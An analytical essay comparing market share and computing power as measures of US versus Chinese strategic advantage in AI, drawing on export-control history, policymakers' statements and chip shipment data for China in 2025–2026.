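# Market Share or Computing Power: How to Measure a Country's Strategic Advantage in AI

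## The disagreement and who holds each view

People who say that a country leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI) are usually using one of two measures. The first is market share, or how much of the world buys the country's AI chips and uses its AI models. The second is computing power, or compute, which is how much capacity the country's own developers have for building and running the most capable systems. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China. It matters most for whether American companies may sell advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, a policy Washington has changed several times since 2022. Such a sale raises both the American share of the chip market and a Chinese developer's compute.

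David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Donald Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, gave one of the plainest statements of the market-share view. At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025, he said that if, in five years, American technology made up "80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view", MeriTalk reported. In the same talk, according to CIO Dive, he said that if Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, is everywhere and has 80 percent of the market, "that means we lost".

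"The metric is market share," Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He meant a share of the whole AI stack, which he defines as chips, models and the applications people build on them. He suggested measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to track and bill the use of a model. Axios called the idea aspirational because outsiders would struggle to measure the use of Chinese systems.

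Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, had argued that spring for using computing power as the measure. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but thought this mattered less than it seemed to, because America's real advantage was its total compute. A chart in the article shows the United States with 77 percent of compute capacity and China with 12 percent.

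Heim's 77 percent is close to Sacks's 80 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Sacks sorts the world's compute by who made the technology, so a chip from the American company Nvidia counts as American even in a Shanghai data centre. Heim sorts it by which country has the capacity. In principle, the United States could score 80 percent on Sacks's measure while Chinese companies owned half the world's AI chips.

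Few people in this debate rely on only one measure. In the same June talk, Sacks also asked for "a large compute differential between the United States and China" and said that advanced chips should not go to adversaries. On the other side, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told senators in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the decisive factor was "likely to be compute", but he also said that America should want its AI stack to dominate global markets. He objected to counting chip sales inside China as part of that success.

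So the dispute is about what to do when the two aims conflict. At the conference where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued that selling chips to China defeats the market-share aim itself, because even older chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and so slow its technical progress. Their arguments depend on how much Chinese developers gain from the chips and how much Huawei loses when they buy American.

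### Chips, models and the chain between them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the calculation that produces the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Inference is running the finished model for its users. A developer pays for training whether or not anyone uses the model, but the cost of inference grows with every question.

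Both kinds of work consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. AI chips, also called accelerators, do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google has its TPUs and Huawei has its Ascend series. Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's.

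A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Training one has become a very large industrial project. Heim describes a shift from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access, as Anthropic does. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, and two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, used it as the base for their own models. ChinaTechNews reported in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that Sacks cited both cases in July 2026 and concluded that a model Americans have downloaded and retrained is no longer Chinese. Such models are hard to count as either Chinese or American, which is a problem for anyone who measures leadership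 by use.

The supply chain behind such a model begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States but leaves their manufacture to others, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC needs machines that very few companies can build. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* names the main suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon; Tokyo Electron in Japan; and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies make much of this memory.

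Server companies such as Super Micro, Lenovo and Foxconn build the chips into computers. Data-centre operators install the computers and find the electricity to run them. Some operators use the compute themselves and others, like Oracle, rent it out. Model developers train and run their models on compute that they own or rent, and application companies build products on the models. The person who types a question usually doesn't know which chip is used to answer it. China has companies at almost all of these stages. Its chip factories are a weak point, partly because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them its most advanced machines.

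Governments can intervene at several stages through export controls, laws that require a licence to sell or transfer listed technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips. Its foreign direct product rule also applies outside the country, so a factory in Taiwan that uses American tools or software may need an American licence before it makes chips for Huawei.

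BIS also sets the standard for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial," applicants should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review gives officials much more freedom to approve. Rules on shipping chips leave a gap because a Chinese company can rent a chip over the internet without moving it. Feith told the senators that in such cases the chip stays outside China, but the compute and most of the strategic benefit go there.

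### US policy from October 2022 to November 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) gives most of the dates. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the chip limits in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In April 2025, under Trump, it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip modified for that market, but it reversed the decision that summer. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which promotes exports of the full American stack to allies. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could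 buy the more powerful H200, and the rule that put this into effect dates from 15 January 2026, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences for advanced chips. On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access took effect and BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

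### The positions in December 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 put the market-share view under pressure. In October the *New York Times* reported allegations that an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was helping to direct restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Congressional Research Service adds that Megaspeed reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia used by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. A measure based on sales would count these as American successes, but the Senate Banking Committee took a different view and called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify on 3 December.

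Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened by saying that the race "is not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The remark is limited evidence of how he would measure advantage, because he was speaking about smuggling and compliance with the law. He offered no rival measure, only the aims of American leadership, sovereignty and "dominance for generations to come". But he also described Chinese developers' remote use of American chips as a harm in itself, which makes sense only if it matters who has the compute, regardless of who sold it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the chips should be kept from China and accused Huang of putting profit before security.

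Huang's position had shifted, at least in emphasis. In October 2025, he warned that policies that harm China often harm the United States too, sometimes more (Ma, 2025). In April 2026, he argued heatedly for chip sales to China in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the December hearing, he does not ask to sell to China. He sets out the principles that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should always have "the most advanced chips first" and be able to get more of them than any other country.

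The first of these principles is close to Sacks's measure. The second borrows from Heim's but is weaker than it sounds, because it puts American developers ahead of Chinese developers but requires no particular size of gap. It would hold even if American developers could get 1.1 million of the newest chips and Chinese developers could get a million a few months later, though that gap would be too small to count as Sacks's "large compute differential".

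Huang made a concession more damaging to Nvidia in the hearing itself. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang said that, regretfully, he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Because this admission hurts the company, it is better evidence than a principle that serves Nvidia's interests.

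The administration kept both aims. In January its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the H200 decision in a BIS release by saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule in November, it again supported worldwide adoption of American technology, but this time also warned about uses that threaten national security. The new rule gives up some American sales to limit Chinese compute. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies.

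Sacks had left his post as adviser by then, though in July 2026 he was still co-chair of the President's council of advisers on science and technology. He also measured the American lead by how many months Chinese developers trail American ones, rather than by market share or compute. He put the gap at three to six months in June 2025 and at six to nine months a year later, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Both figures are his own estimates, and both times he used them to argue against regulation at home.

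### What the parties sell

Nvidia makes money on chips sold in any country, so it gains from any policy that treats worldwide sales as national strength. The Congressional Research Service notes that the approval of H20 sales in 2025 reportedly followed advocacy by Huang, and that he and Trump appear to have negotiated some of the terms directly. Huang's support for open-weight models fits the same interest, because a model that anyone may run gives more people a reason to buy chips.

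The Congressional Research Service cites some experts who think the controls have also helped Nvidia by keeping Huawei from having its most advanced chips made at TSMC. Nvidia would benefit most from free sales to China combined with tight limits on Chinese chip manufacturing.

The US government now has a financial interest in chip sales too. Its terms for the H20 gave it 15 percent of the proceeds, and it asked for 25 percent for the H200. Axios pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the market-share argument. If revenue helps Huawei develop faster, it should also help American chipmakers, and the government is taking part of theirs.

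On the other side, Anthropic and other developers of closed models gain when their rivals have less compute. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and charges for access. Chinese developers such as Moonshot give their weights away, and each improvement in a free model makes a paid one harder to sell. Chip controls hold those competitors back at no cost to Anthropic. In July 2026, Sacks alleged a commercial motive, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was attacking efforts to label Chinese open-weight models as the product of stolen technology, not discussing chip sales, but the motive he alleged would apply to both. Google is harder to place because it sells closed models and also designs AI chips.

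Export controls have also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026, after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the administration directed it to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for all users, and the Commerce Department lifted the restriction a few weeks later. Anthropic therefore has some reason to fear a powerful licensing agency, even one that restrains its competitors.

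The companies prefer one measure for commercial reasons, but that doesn't settle whether the measure is right. Krishnan came to the White House from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025), and Sacks described his job as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington. Heim and Feith, who argued for compute, worked at research institutes that sell neither chips nor models, though Feith also used his testimony to call for a particular package of export-control bills.

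## What strategic advantage means and how a number can indicate it

Strategic advantage is a country's lasting ability to do things in military, economic or political affairs that a rival cannot do or cannot stop. Market share and the stock of AI chips are proxies for this advantage, which is what governments ultimately want.

Many useful things give no strategic advantage in this sense. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) rates an asset by multiplying three factors: how much it matters to the economy or the military, how large its side effects are on others in the country (which companies and armed services ignore when they act alone), and how far those effects go to one nation and not its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make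 or buy it. Basic medical research helps everyone, including rivals. The same is partly true of an open-weight model, since both sides can download it.

### Four things people mean by advantage

Strategic advantage can mean a capability lead, where a country's AI systems can do something its rival's cannot. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws that the best human experts had missed. The bank expects China to develop comparable technology, so the value of this lead depends on what the leading country can do before its rival catches up.

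Strategic advantage can also mean the power to cut others off. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make a foreign government or company do what it otherwise would not. A threat to stop selling works only if refusing would leave the target worse off than giving in. The IMF (2026) accordingly sets two conditions for a choke point: the supplier has a dominant share of the target's market, and the target can't easily find an alternative.

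Advantage can also mean economic gain, through export earnings or higher output at home. Finally, it can mean a country's influence over standards and norms, which leads others to build to its technical interfaces and adopt its rules. Political scientists call this structural power because it shapes the conditions under which everyone acts and then requires little direct pressure. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China's method is to develop a technology at home, show that it works and then use that success to shape global standards in favour of Chinese companies.

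A country can have one of these advantages without the others. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a plausible future in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. The question of which country is ahead would then have no single answer.

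Sacks mostly has standards in mind. "We want our technology to become the standard," he said in his June 2025 talk, and he proposed measuring this by market share, MeriTalk reported. But CIO Dive reported that he also said winning requires out-innovating the competition and building the most infrastructure. Krishnan told Axios that the aims were economic dominance and national security. Commentary discusses the power to cut others off more openly. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure AI runs on, to which American export controls and data laws can apply.

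Many people who measure advantage by computing power have in mind a lead in capability, often an extreme one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, will dominate for a century. Heim, writing for RAND, focuses on economic gain instead. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that a country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many of them to work.

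So Heim and Krishnan largely share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it. Krishnan's answer to Amodei, that selling chips to China holds Huawei back, was also a factual claim that evidence could disprove.

Some of the dispute is about goals, but much of the disagreement over goals comes from different forecasts. JPMorganChase traces the Biden administration's emphasis on restricting China to an assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. Anyone who believes this will put a capability lead above everything else, because the winner could take the other three advantages later. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes and questions the same belief. People have good reason to care more about customers and standards if they expect the two countries to stay within months of each other for decades. Two people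 who agree on every forecast could still disagree about how much export income a month's lead in cyber operations is worth, but the public argument rarely addresses such tradeoffs.

### Cause, result and component

If a country has both a high market share and a strategic advantage, the share may be a cause of the advantage, a result of it, or part of it. These possibilities call for different policies.

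Market share can itself create an advantage, as it did for supercomputers in the 1980s. Ding and Dafoe describe how makers learned from each generation of machines how to build the next, while early market share led to libraries of software that competitors lacked. Selling more machines early therefore improved the later ones. Market share didn't have this effect in steel, because production methods had become standard and spread easily. Washington was more willing to make concessions in trade disputes over steel than over supercomputers.

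When people choose a model because it is good, its market share is a result of its quality. The share is then useful evidence of quality, but raising it doesn't make the model any better. If a country's models had 60 percent of world use purely on merit, its government could set a target of 80 percent and pay foreigners' bills until use reached that level. The models would be no better than before, and they might fall behind if serving the new users took up chips that developers needed for training. The higher share would then mislead anyone who treated it as a sign of quality. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

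Low prices can have the same effect without any government target. Dong Jielin, in Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), cites data from Vercel, an American company that routes requests to many models. Chinese open models handled about a third of the tokens on its service but received less than 4 percent of what users spent. A country could win on Krishnan's token count by charging almost nothing, but it would give up much of the economic gain.

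Market share is most clearly a component of strategic advantage when a customer would suffer if supplies stopped. That dependence is itself power, whether or not anyone uses it. Two examples in Ding and Dafoe show that a large share gives the supplier this power in some cases but not others. Before the Second World War, Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo of 1941 did devastating harm to its forces. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War, but Britain had the power over Germany because its navy cut off the supply. Germany also held out longer than it might have because its chemists had found a way to make nitrogen compounds artificially.

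Compute can also be a cause, a result or a component of strategic advantage. It is a cause if it makes better models possible, and a result if investors pay for data centres because a country's developers are already ahead. On Heim's account it is close to a component, because the capacity to run millions of AI workers is itself the economic advantage. A government that subsidises data centres is assuming that compute is a cause or a component. If compute is mainly a result of having good developers, the country may not make good use of the data centres it subsidises.

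Definitions can distort a figure even when the theory behind it is sound. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in high-technology industries, and officials responded by setting up councils and commissions. Ding and Dafoe cite a later recalculation for 1985 to 1988 that counted high-technology products instead of whole industries, which turned a deficit of $17 billion into a surplus of $3.5 billion. The original method included scales and cash registers because they were in the same industry category as computers.

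### Three invented countries

Each of the following countries does well on one way of counting and badly on another. They exist in separate imaginary worlds.

If country A sells 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a rival trains the best model on them, A is winning by Sacks's measure. But the rival is probably ahead in compute access, since it has bought the chips and put them to use, and it clearly leads in capability. If the model can break into computer networks, the rival's intelligence services can use it and A's cannot, because making the chips gives A no right to use the model.

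A has some power to cut the rival off, but less than one might expect from its 80 percent market share. The chips it has already delivered will keep working, and so will the rival's current model, so A can only threaten the next one. The strength of that threat depends on the 20 percent of chips that A doesn't sell. Suppose the rival has been buying half of the world's chips, all from A. If A cut it off, other makers couldn't expand and nobody resold A's chips, the rival could at most buy everyone else's output, which would give it 40 percent of its old supply. If A had 95 percent of the market, the rival could get only 10 percent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* similarly concludes that, in trade and finance generally, a country's power rises disproportionately as it comes close to controlling the whole supply of something.

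A gains economically from chip revenue. The rival also gains, by selling access to the model and using it at home, and the case does not show which country gains more. The two countries share influence over standards. A has influence because programmers everywhere write software for its chips. The rival decides how the model behaves, including which questions it will not answer.

The United States is partly in this position already, although its own models are still the best. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick, 2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American data centres full of American chips help bring Chinese models to users around the world. Some of the money goes back to China, since Moonshot requires companies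 with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms if they serve its Kimi K3 model. Each such deployment adds to both America's share in chips and China's share in models, which complicates Krishnan's idea of a single share for the whole stack.

**Country B trains the best model and has no market share abroad.** It has the full capability lead, and its army, spies and scientists can all use the model. It can't cut anyone off, because nobody abroad depends on it. Whether others can cut B off depends on where it gets its chips. If it buys them from a country like A, its lead may last only until the next generation of chips.

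B can still make a large economic gain by using the model throughout its own economy, but it has no export income, so taxpayers or domestic customers must pay for the next model. It also has almost no influence over standards, because foreigners build on the models available to them. Even so, a measure that scores B at zero is hard to defend, because a hostile neighbour that based its plans on B's market share would be making a serious mistake. The best reply from those who favour market share is that B's lead will not last without foreign revenue. That claim treats share as a cause of advantage, and it may or may not be true.

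**Country C hosts large data centres that foreigners own and use.** C sells neither chips nor models, so it has no market share. It scores high on compute if analysts assign compute to the country where the machines stand, and near zero if they assign it to the country whose developers use them. C has no capability lead, because the models belong to the foreign owners. It earns rent and taxes but must supply the electricity. It can write rules for data inside its borders, though owners who dislike the rules may build their next site elsewhere.

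C does have some power to cut others off, since it could seize the buildings or switch off the electricity. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power, where a country that relies on another's airfields may lose access to them in a crisis. It proposes measuring a nation's AI power by its total compute and number of frontier models, and reporting separately how much of each the nation controls by itself. A tenant in C would have a high total but a lower controlled share. C could probably cut tenants off only once, because they would not come back and the supplier could refuse to replace the chips as they age.

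### The arguments step by step

The case for market share combines claims that its supporters usually make separately.

1. Sales of chips and models pay for the research that keeps a country's technology ahead.
2. Customers who build on that technology become dependent on it, because leaving would cost them more than a better or cheaper rival would save.
3. Their dependence gives the supplying country power over them.
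4. Therefore the country with the largest market share has the strategic advantage.

The claim about research funding does not rely on the other claims, and could be true even if every customer were free to leave tomorrow. It treats market share only as a cause of a capability lead. Someone who relies on this claim alone has accepted that capability is what counts, and should oppose any sale that helps a rival's models more than the revenue helps one's own. The claims about dependence and power each require the other, and together they make market share a component of advantage.

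The premises also conflict with one another. To use power over a customer, a country has to stop selling or credibly threaten to, which costs it the revenue in premise 1. Ding and Dafoe found this conflict in the market for chipmaking machines, where American companies had about half of world sales. If the United States cut off Chinese buyers, European and Japanese suppliers could take the business and grow stronger. Threats also weaken the dependence in premise 2, because customers who expect a cut-off look for other suppliers. Rhodium Group reports that the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 made open-weight models more attractive, since nobody can revoke access to them. A dominant country may therefore do better to promise restraint, as Clayton and colleagues argue, and keep its customers. But if it can never use its power, its market share overstates how much power it has.

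The case for compute runs in a single chain.

1. A country whose developers have more compute produces better models.
2. Better models give strategic advantage.
3. The country can keep its lead in compute for long enough to benefit.
4. Therefore the country with the most compute has the strategic advantage.

If any of the first three steps fails, so does the conclusion. Country A shows that premise 1 must count the compute developers can use, because making the chips is not enough. Country B shows that premise 2 is plausible for military capability but weak for standards. Harithas would also change what premise 1 counts. Writing for CSIS, he calls compute the principal unit of measurement but adds that "national compute totals are not what matter". He thinks the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the best American models.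 It might do that with a much smaller national total.

Heim's argument doesn't need premise 1. He accepts that a country with less compute may still train an excellent model, much as a company with few production lines can still make one flagship product. But he argues in RAND that the country can't run that model for enough people, try out as many other approaches or support as many competing developers. In his account, more compute lets a country do more AI work, which leads to economic gain. The national total is the right figure for that argument, though Harithas warns against using it. If Chinese developers matched the best American model tomorrow, this would seriously weaken premise 1 of the usual argument but leave Heim's version largely unaffected.

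Both men expect China's difficulties to grow as the largest projects need more chips, which supports premise 3. Harithas also says the premise could fail, because Chinese researchers who are short of chips have every reason to look for methods that need far fewer of them. The premise concerns time as much as size. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's in November 2026 and the lead in models at six to nine months. If those figures are right, a very large lead in compute was producing a fairly short lead in capability, and the case for compute depends on what a country can do with those months or on Heim's argument about scale.

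## What market share counts in chips and in models

David Sacks measures winning by a share of the world's compute, and Sriram Krishnan would measure it by a share of tokens. Most market-share figures in the debate instead count chips shipped to one country or files downloaded from one website. Changing the unit or how the market is defined can change which side is ahead. China's chip market in the first half of 2026 is an example.

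### Chips shipped in China

IDC, a market research firm, counts the AI chips that each maker ships to Chinese data centres. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) relays figures from an IDC report that Reuters saw. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips between January and June, which gave it 34 percent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year, from about 1.2 million, while Huawei's had risen from a little over 300,000.

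Nvidia still had the largest share of any company, but Chinese companies together probably had more than American ones. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Together with Huawei, they had 47 percent, and IDC tracks six more Chinese suppliers. If the American chipmaker AMD kept the 4 percent it had in 2025, and no other foreign company sold much, Chinese makers had about 62 percent. This combined share is more relevant to a debate about countries than the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei in the headlines.

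A company's market share depends just as much on which products count as part of the market. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor newsletter and a weak source, gives IDC's total as 2.008 million chips and splits it into 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million accelerators of other designs, such as Huawei's. If the split is right, Nvidia had 34 percent of all AI chips and 68 percent of GPUs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a concentration figure is informative when customers would find it hard to replace the products inside the market with anything outside it. Chinese companies train and run models on both kinds of chip, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is the better measure here, and the 68 percent figure would be misleading.

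Jensen Huang describes a much longer fall, telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before export controls shut it out, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He gave no year or unit of measurement, and a steep fall helps his case against the controls. The evidence for the recent part of the decline is stronger because IDC measured Nvidia's share at both its start and end. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards that reached Chinese customers in 2025, or 55 percent.

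Other estimates differ widely. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent in 2025, whereas IDC put Huawei at only 20 percent. For 2026, Bernstein predicted about 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei. About two weeks before the IDC figures came out, Huawei's chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, although ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Xu may have been counting revenue or later months, and he has a commercial interest in the claim.

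Where IDC's figures for Chinese chipmakers can be checked against other sources, they are close. IDC reports that Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's compute, estimates that Huawei made 800,000. IDC's figure for Cambricon is 116,000, and the company reported selling 117,436 in its annual report.

IDC's Nvidia count is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's. IDC's 2.2 million cards in China would be almost half of the 4.5 million that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold worldwide that year. Yet Epoch also estimates that China accounted for only about 13 percent of Nvidia's AI computing revenue between early 2024 and April 2025. The most likely explanation is that IDC includes many cheaper cards. Epoch tracks Nvidia's flagship chips, leaves out gaming cards and treats sales of the lower-grade L40 as zero. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%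 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300.

### The same chips weighted by speed

H100-equivalents adjust for differences in chip speed. The usual method, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is rated at 512 trillion, or 0.26 of an H100. A maker's share of computing power is its chip count times the average speed of its chips, divided by the total computing power of all makers' chips.

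Huawei's average comes from Epoch's forecast that the company's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's average depends on which chips made up the 678,000, so the table includes several possibilities. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet the export rules, counts as about 0.15. The H200 counts as 1 because it matches the H100's rated speed and differs mainly in memory. The other two weights are invented for the example: 2.5 for a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Cambricon's 0.26 for all 758,000 chips from the remaining makers.

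| Assumption about Nvidia's chips | Nvidia | Huawei | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of units) | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| All H20s | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Nine-tenths H20s, one-tenth Blackwells | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| All H200s | 56% | 28% | 16% |

Nvidia supplied more computing power than Huawei only if its average chip was at least half as fast as an H100. If it sold a mixture of H20s and H200s, about 40 percent would have to have been H200s. That looks unlikely for the first half of 2026. Washington had approved H200 sales by then, but the Associated Press reported in June that they had stalled because Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had already found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. So Huawei probably ranked first by computing power,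 whereas IDC ranked Nvidia ahead of it.

Smuggling could change that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is more than Huawei's output for 2025. If IDC's count excludes smuggled chips, and the legal Nvidia chips were all H20s, another 234,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in over six months would have brought Nvidia level. At the invented weight of 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, that is about 94,000 Blackwell chips.

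Rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C is rated at about 77 percent of an H100's speed, but researchers at DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch adds that Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips achieve less of their rated speed in practice.

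Counting chips in H100-equivalents also leaves out differences in memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT contain the same computing die, so they count equally. But the 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second between its memory and its processor, while the 950PR can move only 1.6. This makes the 950DT much better for generating answers, because a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes.

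Prices suggest that Chinese buyers care about these things. An H20 cost roughly $11,400 in 2025 by Epoch's estimate, or about $76,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $14,000 each. Chinese customers were apparently willing to pay Nvidia more than five times as much for the same rated speed. Scarcity may explain some of the difference, but they were probably also paying for things that rated speed doesn't measure.

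### Share of revenue

Revenue gives a different ratio from either units or computing power for the same six months. Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. At that price, its 572,000 chips brought in about $4.6 billion. If Nvidia's chips were all H20s sold at the 2025 price, they brought in about $7.7 billion. Nvidia would then lead Huawei by 1.2 to 1 in units and 1.7 to 1 in revenue, while Huawei led by more than 3 to 1 in computing power. These prices are rough, but Nvidia would still lead in revenue even if they were quite far off.

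Which figure to use depends on the claim. Someone who argues that sales pay for the next generation of chips needs revenue, or better still profit, while someone worried about what Chinese developers can train needs computing power. Analysts most often publish unit counts, which fit neither argument well but are of some use for judging how many machines run one company's software.

Revenue understates the importance of chips that companies design for themselves. Amazon pays an estimated $4,000 for each of its Trainium2 chips, against more than $20,000 for an H100, and gets about two-thirds of the rated speed. A dollar spent on Trainium2 therefore buys over three times as much computing power. Measured in dollars, Amazon's chips look far less important than they are, and a country's AI industry would appear to shrink if its cloud companies all switched to their own chips.

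### China's market and the world's

Huawei can lead Nvidia in the Chinese market and still produce a small fraction of Nvidia's total computing power. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 23 million and 880,000, or 26 to 1. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The gap is so much wider in computing power because Nvidia sells its fastest chips to customers everywhere except China, so its Chinese sales don't represent its overall output.

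A comparison by revenue falls in between. Nvidia took in $111 billion from AI computing in the nine months to October 2025, about 15 times what Huawei's AI chips reportedly earned in all of 2025.

A comparison of two companies also leaves out the rest of the American industry. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes with Google. They came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will produce all year. Until recently Google kept its TPUs for its own data centres and cloud customers, so a count of chips sold on the open market would have missed them.

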